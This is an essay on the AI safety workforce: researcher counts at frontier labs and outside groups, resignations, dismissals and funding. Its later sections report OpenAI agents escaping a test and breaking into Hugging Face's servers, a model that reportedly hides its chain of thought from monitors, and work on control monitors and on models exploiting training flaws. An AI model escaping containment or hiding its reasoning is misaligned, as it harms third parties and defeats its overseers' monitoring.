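Some of the nonprofits mainly train or house other people's researchers. Apart Research, MATS, Constellation, PIBBSS and the London Initiative for AI Safety have 83 FTEs between them, and many of their staff probably run programmes instead of doing research. Without these five organisations, the labs have 90 of the remaining 521 FTEs, or 17%.

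### Comparison with 2022

The same author made a similar list three years earlier, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. That post gave a best guess and a range for each organisation.

| Organisation | 2022 estimate | 95% range in 2022 | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 | 15 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 | 40 |
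| Meta | not listed | – | 5 |
| All labs | 55 | – | 90 |
| Everyone else | 222 | – | 514 |
| Labs' share | 20% | – | 15% |

The labs' share fell from 20% to 15% even though their estimated staff grew by 64%. But the 2022 total includes 80 people listed as "Other", whom the author found on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. They were mostly independent researchers, students and participants in programmes such as MATS. The 2025 list has no such category. Without these people, the labs' share in 2022 was 28% (55 of 197 researchers), which makes the fall to 15% much steeper.

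The 2025 list also has 20 entries, totaling 143 FTEs, for groups that existed in 2022 but did not have their own row in the earlier list. The largest are the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which dates from 2018, and MATS, with 20 FTEs each. Without these 20 entries, the labs would have 90 of 461 FTEs in 2025, or 20%. The fairest comparison these lists allow is therefore a fall in the labs' share from 28% to 20%.

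Even that may overstate the fall, because some of the 80 people in the "Other" row probably moved to new organisations that are on the 2025 list. Apollo Research, which has 19 FTEs on the 2025 list, grew out of MATS.

New organisations account for the whole decline in the labs' share. Those founded in 2023 or later have 243 of the 604 FTEs in 2025, and three outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Goodfire, have 110 of those. Among organisations that appear on both lists, the labs' share rose from 33% to 38%, because the labs grew faster than the older outside groups.

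I would not put much weight on any of these changes, because the 2022 ranges are so wide. Moving DeepMind's figure alone from the bottom of its range to the top would raise the labs' share that year from 15% to 30%. The drop at OpenAI from 20 people to 15 is consistent with a former researcher's claim, reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024. But a difference of five people between two guesses could easily be an error.

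### Why the list can't show the labs' share in 2016

The 2025 post also charts the number of researchers in each year since 2010. The chart can't be used to calculate the labs' share for the whole decade, because it gives each organisation its 2025 staff count in every year since it was founded. For example, it shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began.

The same assumption gives OpenAI 15 safety researchers in 2016. With DeepMind's 30, that makes 45 of the method's 108 FTEs for that year, or 42%. The total of 108 is far too high. A reader who knew the field in 2015 thought at most 30 people were doing such work then, while the chart showed about 50. The 2022 post also cites estimates of about 30 people in 2017 and 50 in 2020. An earlier version of the model assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding, which is more realistic but still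 doesn't measure how many people worked there in any given year.

### How many safety researchers the labs have

Several readers of the 2025 post thought its lab figures were too low. One believed Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people instead of 30. That correction alone would raise the labs' share only from 15% to 16%. The author agreed that the figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic could be underestimates, because both companies were growing quickly and staff outside the safety teams may spend some time on safety.

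The post's separate list of governance and advocacy staff also suggests that the lab estimates are rough. It gives OpenAI and DeepMind ten people each, the same as in 2022, and has no entry for Anthropic.

The labs have declined to publish their own figures. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, estimated how many people work on safety for Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, which also appeared in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. Using LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources, the firm identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so at most 3.4% of their staff worked on safety by this measure.

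OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for Anthropic staff "materially understates" how many people there work on reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. This may well be true, but outsiders can't check it, and a company has an obvious reason to count as many employees as possible as safety staff.

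The figure of 119 is about three times the 40 that the 2025 list gives for Anthropic. Some of the difference could be growth over the roughly six months between the two estimates, but different definitions probably explain more of it. Glass.ai counted people who keep AI tools secure or prevent them from harming users' mental health, and even people who had taken part in bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Few of these people would count as alignment researchers.

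Including security staff could make a particularly large difference to the count. One analysis of an AI safety job board found that nearly half of the positions at AI labs required information security skills. A lab that hires many people to protect its models from theft will rank high on a broad count of safety staff, even if it does little alignment research.

If Glass.ai's count of 373 replaced the lab figures on the 2025 list, except for the five people at Meta, the labs would have 42% of the total. That overstates the labs' share, because it applies a broad definition to them and a narrow one to everyone else. For a fair comparison, Glass.ai would have to search for safety staff outside the labs in the same way.

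### Who is missing outside the labs

The list also undercounts people outside the labs. A researcher at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that the centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 on the list. The 2022 post first put the centre at 30, then revised that to 25. If estimates vary this much for a well-known group with a public staff page, the figures for lesser-known groups could be much further off.

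The same reader pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. The only Chinese entry on the technical list is Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with ten FTEs. That group can't represent the whole country, because China has two of the three most prolific institutions in ETO's broad count of safety articles.

University researchers who don't call their work AI safety are probably a larger omission. The list counts people at organisations known for safety, so it will miss a professor whose students study how to attack language models, unless the group is known in the field. The author accepted this criticism.

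The 804 conference safety papers from 2026 with no visible tie to a safety organisation or funder give some idea of how many researchers could be added to the 2025 list. If each paper took one person-year, they represent 804 FTEs, more than the entire list. At half a person-year each, they represent about 400. The number of people to add would be somewhat smaller, because some authors belong to university groups already on the list and the search for ties missed some affiliations.

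Fellows are another large group. The list counts MATS as 20 FTEs, although MATS (2026) says that each cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. A rough estimate from spring 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish safety research fellowships that year. If each of them did three months of full-time research, that would amount to 500 to 625 FTEs. Their true contribution is probably lower, because some programmes are short or part-time and many fellows are still learning. But leaving fellows out entirely understates the size of the outside workforce.

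Another reader noticed that each new version of the list had raised the estimates for past years, and calculated that the 2025 total would be 50% to 100% too low if that pattern continued. Such an undercount would not change the labs' share if the list missed the same proportion of people in every sector.

### How much the share could change

The table shows the labs' share if their staff are two, three or five times the listed number, and if the list gains 400 or 800 outside researchers. The factor of three matches the gap between the two estimates for Anthropic. The extra outsiders could be university researchers, fellows or both.

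| Lab staff | Outsiders as listed (514) | 400 more outsiders | 800 more outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| As listed (90) | 15% | 9% | 6% |
| Twice as many (180) | 26% | 16% | 12% |
| Three times as many (270) | 34% | 23% | 17% |
| Five times as many (450) | 47% | 33% | 26% |

Correcting only the lab figures greatly increases the labs' share, but correcting the outside figures too can bring it back to about where it started. With three times as many lab staff and 800 more outsiders, the share is 17%. I think the middle of the table is more plausible than its corners, which would put the labs at roughly 10% to 35% of the people doing technical safety research. This range is a judgement based on rough numbers, and a reliable staff count from each lab would narrow it considerably.

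The labs would need more than 514 safety researchers to outnumber the outsiders as listed. Glass.ai estimated far fewer, 373 across four companies, even with a broad definition. The labs might exceed 514 if they are right that Glass.ai missed many people, but most of those people would also have to be doing research.

### Where fellows end up

Fellowship programmes supply many of the field's new researchers, so data on their alumni could show whether labs are hiring a growing share of them. The available surveys are a poor guide to this. In MATS's own 2024 survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, the most common answers were working or interning on alignment or control (49%) and doing alignment research independently (29%). The first category would include both someone at Anthropic and someone at a small nonprofit. Three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, but two of them answered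 too late to be included in the survey's statistics.

A later survey does have a category for frontier labs, but its results are hard to believe. MATS received 123 responses in the third quarter of 2025 and breaks down 106 of them by cohort. Averaged over those cohorts, about 81% of respondents appear to work at a frontier lab and 95% at an AI safety organisation. The two groups could overlap if "AI safety organisation" includes labs. But in its written summary, MATS says that 50% to 80% or more work at an AI safety nonprofit or company. That is hard to reconcile with 81% at frontier labs unless many people have two jobs or MATS also counts labs as AI safety companies in the summary. MATS may well have made an error in processing the answers for the frontier-lab column.

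MATS gives no response rate for this survey and warns that the more engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. This could bias the split between employers in either direction. Alumni with prestigious jobs at labs may be more eager to report them, while those at nonprofits may be more likely to answer because they have stayed closer to MATS.

Looking up alumni online avoids the bias that arises when only some people answer a survey. One researcher looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and concluded that roughly 80% were still working in AI safety. About 30 (4.5%) worked at frontier labs but not on their safety teams. This is useful evidence against the worry that the programmes mostly train people to build more capable models, though the researcher judged quickly who counted as working in safety and did not formally define the term. The researcher also gave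 no figure for alumni on the labs' safety teams, which is needed to compare the labs with other employers.

Adding up the alumni totals of different programmes would exaggerate the supply of researchers, because some people do more than one fellowship. The same profiles show that 139 of the 647 alumni had done at least one other fellowship, 72 of them after the one being studied.

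## Researchers and teams that moved, 2016 to 2026

The staff lists for 2022 and 2025 give totals but little information about where people came from or went next. Many of the best-known alignment researchers have moved between labs, universities, nonprofits and government, some three or four times. Until about 2023, the labs gained more people than they lost through these moves. In 2026, several prominent researchers left the labs, but too few to change the labs' share much.

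### Nonprofits, university centres and the first lab teams

In 2016 only a handful of organisations worked on alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, in 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. The AI professor David Krueger recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (December 2025) that until quite recently most academics thought the subject "very fringe".

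The labs took up alignment research at about the same time as Berkeley did. DeepMind had attracted people interested in alignment since the early 2010s because, according to Transformer, it offered more resources and research time than a university could. OpenAI, founded at the end of 2015, soon had safety researchers too. In 2017 the two companies published a joint paper on training a system from people's choices between pairs of its behaviours, an early form of the human-feedback methods that chatbots now depend on. The paper's first author, Paul Christiano, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021.

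There was therefore no long period when only universities did alignment research. Safety jobs at labs were also more like academic jobs than they are now. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from the commercial side and that this would probably be harder today.

### The departures of 2021

Around the end of 2020 a group of OpenAI employees left, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic under Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research. This was the decade's most important move for the balance between labs, but it barely changed the balance between labs and everyone else, because the researchers left one frontier developer for a company that soon became another. Anthropic released no model to the public until 2023, so someone counting in 2021 might have classed its staff as outside the frontier developers.

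Christiano's departure took expertise out of the labs. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked on evaluating frontier models at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*. Hilton now runs the nonprofit. Its evaluation team became a separate organisation, METR, in 2023, so former OpenAI employees helped create the best-known outside tester of OpenAI's models.

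### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its task was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over the four years.

The promise was smaller than "20% of OpenAI's compute" suggests, because the 20% applied to a total fixed in 2023. If OpenAI's total compute had since grown fivefold, the promised amount would have been 4% of it. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received its 20%.

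Superalignment was only one part of OpenAI's safety work. In December 2023, according to *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, a team called Safety Systems dealt with misuse of existing products while Superalignment dealt with future models. So the end of Superalignment was a loss mainly to long-term alignment research, the part of safety work that a narrow definition of alignment counts.

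The team lasted less than a year. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed one of its members, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He disputed this, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Sutskever and Leike left in May, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic.

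OpenAI put John Schulman, one of its founders, in charge of the safety work that remained, but he left for Anthropic in August. He wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to technical work, and he said he was not leaving because of a lack of support at OpenAI, according to 24 Канал's *OpenAI продовжує трясти*, a Ukrainian report from that month. His explanation suggests that not everyone who left OpenAI that year did so in protest. Leike and Schulman both stayed at frontier developers, so the collapse of the labs' most prominent alignment team probably moved more people between labs than out of them.

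### Two closures at universities

Universities lost two well-known groups in 2024. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April, 19 years after Bostrom founded it. In its closing statement, the institute blamed its relations with the philosophy faculty, which had stopped it from hiring and raising money since 2020. New York University's Alignment Research Group also closed, after its leader, Sam Bowman, had gone to work at Anthropic.

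The two closures are often mentioned together but seem to have had different causes. The closure of Bowman's group fits the idea that labs hire alignment researchers away from universities. At Oxford, the university was the obstacle, if the institute's account is right.

### Into government and out again

From late 2023, governments were recruiting from both frontier AI developers and organizations outside them. The UK AI Security Institute says it has hired over 30 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at Google Brain, then OpenAI, then DeepMind, and helped develop training from human feedback early on at the last two. He left DeepMind for the institute in December 2023, started in April 2024 and became its chief scientist.

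In *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026 as he was preparing to leave, Irving writes that he had first thought of the move as giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He believed that most of the research he cared about belonged inside a developer, where people have access to the best models. He now calls this "a bad take". He thinks some work goes most smoothly inside a company, such as training at full scale or examining every internal detail of a frontier model. But in his view, people inside the companies come to see that work as the important part, and this, along with some groupthink, limits their safety efforts to a narrow range of strategies.

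AI control, which limits the harm a misaligned model could do, gives his argument some support. When the institute began its research on control, no developer had control measures in place, so its researchers had to simulate the defences before attacking them. Irving writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both since deployed control monitors. This shows that outsiders could work on the problem before the companies had a system to study, though it doesn't prove that the institute's work led the companies to adopt the monitors.

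Irving left for family reasons, to move back to California, where he started a nonprofit called Sequent, later renamed Resolution. Its founders include two others from the institute's alignment team and four people from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to neural networks. One of the four, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work at Timaeus. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. By August 2026 it had merged with Timaeus and had nearly 30, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

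The founders considered joining a lab, which would have given them access to models and better security. They chose independence partly because "we might need to yell", meaning that if they find only obstacles to alignment, they can announce this more loudly from outside. They also thought anyone inside a lab would find it hard to resist the pull towards urgent, mostly experimental work. They had an interest in making this case, since they were recruiting and raising money for the alternative, but Irving had worked both inside and outside labs.

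Resolution, a nonprofit, at first added little to the alignment workforce outside frontier AI developers, because its founders came from government and other nonprofits. According to the announcement, experienced researchers are scarce, and the new organisation may be competing with other outside groups for the same people.

### Did academia lose the subject?

An article in Transformer argues that safety research has followed the rest of AI out of the universities, and that companies and better-funded nonprofits increasingly do the work. The first reason is money. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors and hundreds of millions of dollars, and an average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff. The second is access, since only a developer's employees can see inside its closed models. The third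 is speed, since a researcher who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend months of that time getting a paper through peer review.

The argument about cost is weaker than it seems, because most safety research, like most of the foundation model papers that Hao and colleagues studied, does not involve training a frontier model. Access is a better argument, though Transformer adds that some lab employees report having little more access than academics do. Krueger makes the more careful claim that many researchers *feel* they must work in industry to study the best models, and that feeling may be enough to make them leave.

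The article itself contains some evidence against its main claim. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and says "academia is not hurting for students". Applications to the MATS fellowship programme rose about twentyfold in three years. This shows that many more young researchers want to work on alignment, but it may also show that they look for training outside universities.

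The conference counts are stronger evidence. Most of the safety papers of 2026 had no visible tie to a safety organisation or funder, so many must have come from ordinary university groups. Public money has also arrived through AISI's Alignment Project, which announced in February 2026 that it was funding 60 projects with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. AISI can add computing resources "beyond typical academic reach". According to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), the project sought researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science, and its advisers include the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.

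Universities publish far more on AI safety than they did when most academics dismissed it, although academia has lost some people and centres. Universities may also have lost the lead, since the citation data favour the companies and some of the researchers with the strongest reputations in alignment now work at labs or nonprofits. That would be a loss only compared with a brief period when the whole field was tiny.

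### Resignations and new nonprofits in 2026

OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in July 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president, and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. A merger like this makes it harder for outsiders to count safety staff, whether or not anyone's work changes.

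In the same month a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack, and METR published their findings in late August. Several resignations followed. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team around that time to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that there will be no political will to slow down while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing.

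The resignation that attracted the most attention was Jacob Coxon's. He left Anthropic on 9 September over the risk of human extinction, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Coxon had worked on pre-training for about three years, so no safety team lost a member. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he later told a Stanford audience he was not sure he had been right to leave. He said he might have had more effect by staying and doing safety research, and he did not rule out going back.

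In October, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to researchers. David Robinson had just left OpenAI, where he led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major launches. He blamed the company's culture for his departure in an essay that thezvi quotes at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

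Christiano, by contrast, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee in September. He said at the time that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He described his appointment as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices.

Some people who left labs founded their own organisations. Two former Google researchers founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit building a system that combines human and AI judgement to catch models exploiting flaws in their training. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that the nonprofit has raised $6.5 million. STABL, a new nonprofit announced in AI as Normal Technology's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, will concentrate on how institutions adapt to AI and treats alignment as only one defence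 among many, so it does not belong in a count of alignment organisations.

### The October dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The background was a disagreement about chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the intermediate steps a model writes while working on a problem. Balesni and others at OpenAI wanted companies to agree not to build models that hide these steps. On 1 September a news site claimed that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff suspected the three of leaking model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief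 scientist at Redwood Research, and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him on the app Signal. Greenblatt denies being the source.

OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company cited a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the violations were repeated and not limited to dealings with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman said unapproved use of Signal was one reason, but not the only one.

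The researchers call these reasons a pretext. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He says the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared. Wang says the company told her the reason was her repeated access to an executive's email. A spokeswoman, however, told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. Wang says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it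 at once. All three deny passing confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. The two accounts could also both be partly true. Researchers whose job includes talking to outsiders can still break a rule about how to do it, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who have been making trouble.

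Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make lab employees more cautious about working with outsiders. Korbak says former colleagues are already afraid to. OpenAI says it agrees with the recommendations in the letter the three published and is finalising contracts with outside assessors. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and systems, though not to its model designs. METR's staff still count as outside researchers under a definition based on who pays their salary.

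### What a move does to the measured share

The table shows how the best-documented moves of 2026 affect a count of safety researchers at frontier developers.

| Who | Move | Change in the labs' count |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | UK institute to Resolution | None |
| Greenblatt | Redwood Research to METR | None |
| Christiano | To the OpenAI Foundation's board | None, since a board member is not research staff |
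| Coxon | Left Anthropic | None, since he worked on pre-training |
| Heidecke | Left OpenAI | −1 |
| Benton | Anthropic to METR | −1 |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Dismissed by OpenAI | −3 |
| Robinson | Left OpenAI | −1 if writing safety reports counts as research |

The labs lost five or six people, about 6% of the 90 researchers on the 2025 list, or under 2% of the 373 that Glass.ai counted under its broader definition. New hires rarely make the news, so the labs' safety teams may well have grown over the same months.

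Moves affect a count of papers differently, because the papers a researcher has already written stay credited to the old employer. InstructGPT, for example, lists Leike, Schulman, Hilton and Christiano among its authors. All four have left OpenAI's research staff, Christiano before the paper appeared in 2022, but every new citation of it still adds to OpenAI's total.

Credit can also lag in the other direction. In 2025, before either had joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on chain-of-thought monitoring whose co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Whole counting credits each of the four companies with a full paper, while lead attribution credits none of them. A staff count from the summer of 2026 would have put both lead authors inside frontier developers, but one from late October would not.

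Suppose a field has ten researchers, two at labs and eight elsewhere, who each write one paper a year. After two years, three of the outsiders join labs. At the end of the fourth year, labs employ half the researchers but account for 14 of the 40 papers written, or 35%. If labs published half of what their staff wrote, their share of the public papers would be 21%.

If five of the ten instead start at labs and three leave after two years, the labs again have 14 of the 40 papers but end up employing only 20% of the researchers. A paper count covering several years can therefore be the same whether researchers are moving into the labs or out of them.

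Moves also make the citation figures harder to interpret. If a lab hires people whose work is already widely read, its later papers will attract more citations than a university's even if the lab does nothing to improve their research. Tracking individual researchers as they change employers would help separate the effect of hiring from the effect of the lab, but the studies of companies and universities compare institutions.

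## Who pays for research outside the labs

A researcher who leaves a lab for a nonprofit no longer counts as lab staff, but a lab may still pay for some of the work. Documented grants from frontier developers to outside safety research are small compared with those from charities. Outside researchers depend on the labs more for access to models than for money, and a lab can attach conditions to that access even when it provides no funding.

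### Charities, governments and companies

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the most often credited charity in the conference count, but only about 5% of the safety papers credit it. University salaries and ordinary science grants presumably support most of the other authors, and a search for safety funders would miss that money. Universities and science agencies may therefore pay for more safety papers than the specialised charities.

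The charities matter more to organisations without a university behind them. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $26.1 million in grants from Coefficient Giving in 2026, including one of $22.7 million in October. The largest grant it lists for 2025 was $8.5 million. Epoch mostly studies how fast AI is progressing, so little of this would count as alignment research. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, announced funding for work closer to alignment. It and METR would receive about $38 million from the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by TED, for methods of testing frontier models before release.

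The UK is the best-documented government funder. Based on the range of grant sizes, total funding for the 60 projects in the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is between £3 million and £60 million. The institute also supports METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice on assessing whether developers could lose control of their systems. METR belongs to a consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency, but lists no US government body among its funders.

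The companies' best-known joint fund is the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. It started with just over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). Companies also donate access to their products. MATS's *Financial Transparency* values a 2026 donation of ChatGPT and Codex access from OpenAI at $120,000, or about $1,000 per fellow if it all went to one cohort of 120.

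| Who pays | Who receives it | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $26.1 million | Three grants, March to October 2026 |
| Audacious Project | RAND and METR | About $38 million | Committed October 2024 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 60 projects in the Alignment Project | £3–60 million, from the range of grant sizes | Announced February 2026 |
| European AI Office | METR | "A small part" of METR's income | Current contract |
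| Four companies and several philanthropists | AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Initial commitment, October 2023 |
| OpenAI | MATS | Product access worth $120,000 | March 2026 |

These are payments to particular recipients, not the funders' whole budgets. Several are commitments that recipients may spend over multiple years, so adding up the column or reading it as annual spending would be a mistake.

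### METR's finances

METR is worth examining closely because its job includes judging the labs' claims about their own models. If lab money influenced its work, readers of its reports would have reason to worry.

METR's tax filing for 2024, summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows contributions of $13.6 million, or 99.7% of revenue. The rest was $36,120 of investment income. METR reported no income from selling services, which fits its statement that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. But the summary doesn't list donors, and a gift from a lab would be counted as a contribution like any other, so outsiders have to rely on METR's own list of supporters. That list includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but not Coefficient Giving.

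METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on pay. Its surplus of $5.4 million exactly equaled its net assets at the end of the year, so it seems to have started the year with no reserves of its own.

In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR said that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. It later reported about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, nearly five times what it had asked for and five times its contributions for the whole of 2024. Donors may pay these commitments over several years.

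Nonprofits outside the labs may now find it harder to hire researchers than to raise money. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, wrote in an earlier appeal for donations that fundraising limited METR's recruiting because it had to compete with "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that by the autumn of 2026 she was saying METR struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. If other nonprofits have the same problem, new donations will raise their share of spending well before their share of research.

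METR has also tightened its rules on donations. In the earlier appeal, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes said METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out all donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

Following this rule could mean turning down large gifts. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company matches its employees' donations. Together with a new company fund, these pledges cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. That is $20 billion for every $100 billion Anthropic is worth. Only some of the money will go to AI safety, but even 1% of $20 billion would be $200 million, many times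 METR's annual budget. Nonprofits without such a rule may soon receive large gifts from people whose wealth depends on a frontier developer's success, and a table of funders would probably list those gifts under philanthropy.

METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it describes as "significant" and uses for engineering and general research as well as evaluations. Barnes listed this free access among METR's "conflicting incentives", along with the gifts from lab employees that METR then allowed. METR has since stopped accepting those gifts but kept the access, which would be hard to give up. A donor could pay for METR's use of a public model, but only the developer can let it test an unreleased one.

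### Conditions on support from the labs

The AI Safety Fund was set up to support researchers at universities, research institutes and start-ups. A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, administers the fund, which puts some distance between the companies and the researchers. A committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and experienced grantmakers advises the institute.

The founders did choose the subject, however. The fund's main purpose is to develop red-teaming methods and tests for dangerous capabilities. Both are useful, and the companies had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find flaws in their systems. But Delaney and colleagues expected companies to pursue these subjects for their own reasons. A researcher who wanted to study a neglected topic such as safety by design would have had less reason to apply.

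Anthropic has separately offered to pay third parties to develop evaluations. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* noted that it was not immediately clear how the company would share the results with the rest of the industry. This matters when counting outside research, because a test that an outsider builds for one company's private use adds nothing to public knowledge.

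Fellowships can let a funder influence research through supervision as well as money. In the Anthropic Fellows programme, for example, the company pays the fellows and also provides mentors.

The largest new source of company funding may not go to alignment research. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits, but the example Anthropic gives is help for workers affected by AI. Anthropic has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that problem, about twenty times the AI Safety Fund's starting amount. The new fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so a nonprofit that relied on its grants would depend on Anthropic.

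### Spending inside the labs

Anthropic says in the same announcement that it keeps safety and interpretability research inside the company because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. This overlap makes a lab's safety spending hard to define. If a training method makes a chatbot both safer and more popular, an accountant could count all or none of its cost as safety spending.

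Staff numbers give a rough idea of the scale of spending. The most METR itself paid a member of its technical staff in 2024 was $243,560. At that salary, the 90 lab researchers on the 2025 list would cost about $22 million a year, and the 373 people in Glass.ai's broader count would cost about $91 million. The true figures are probably much higher, because labs tend to pay more than nonprofits and their researchers also use expensive computing power. Even $22 million a year is more than twice the initial size of the AI Safety Fund, which was meant to support many projects over more than a year.

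The labs' share of spending is therefore probably larger than their share of researchers. Four labs employ 15% of the people on the 2025 list. If each of those people costs three times as much as a researcher elsewhere, including computing power, the labs account for 34% of the spending. If each costs five times as much, the share is 47%. Both multiples are assumptions, but the gap between PhD stipends and pay at OpenAI suggests that they are not absurd.

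### Money or publication rights

Some people hold that outside research becomes partly inside research when a lab funds it, whatever the contract allows. Even without censorship, a group that needs its grant renewed next year has a reason to avoid projects that would embarrass the funder, and it may do so without noticing. Anthropic seems to accept part of this argument. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

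Apollo Research, which also tests frontier models, differs from METR on payment. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. In financial auditing, an obvious comparison, companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, but those auditors work under laws and professional rules that AI evaluators mostly lack. The comparison therefore supports paying evaluators only if they are held to similar rules.

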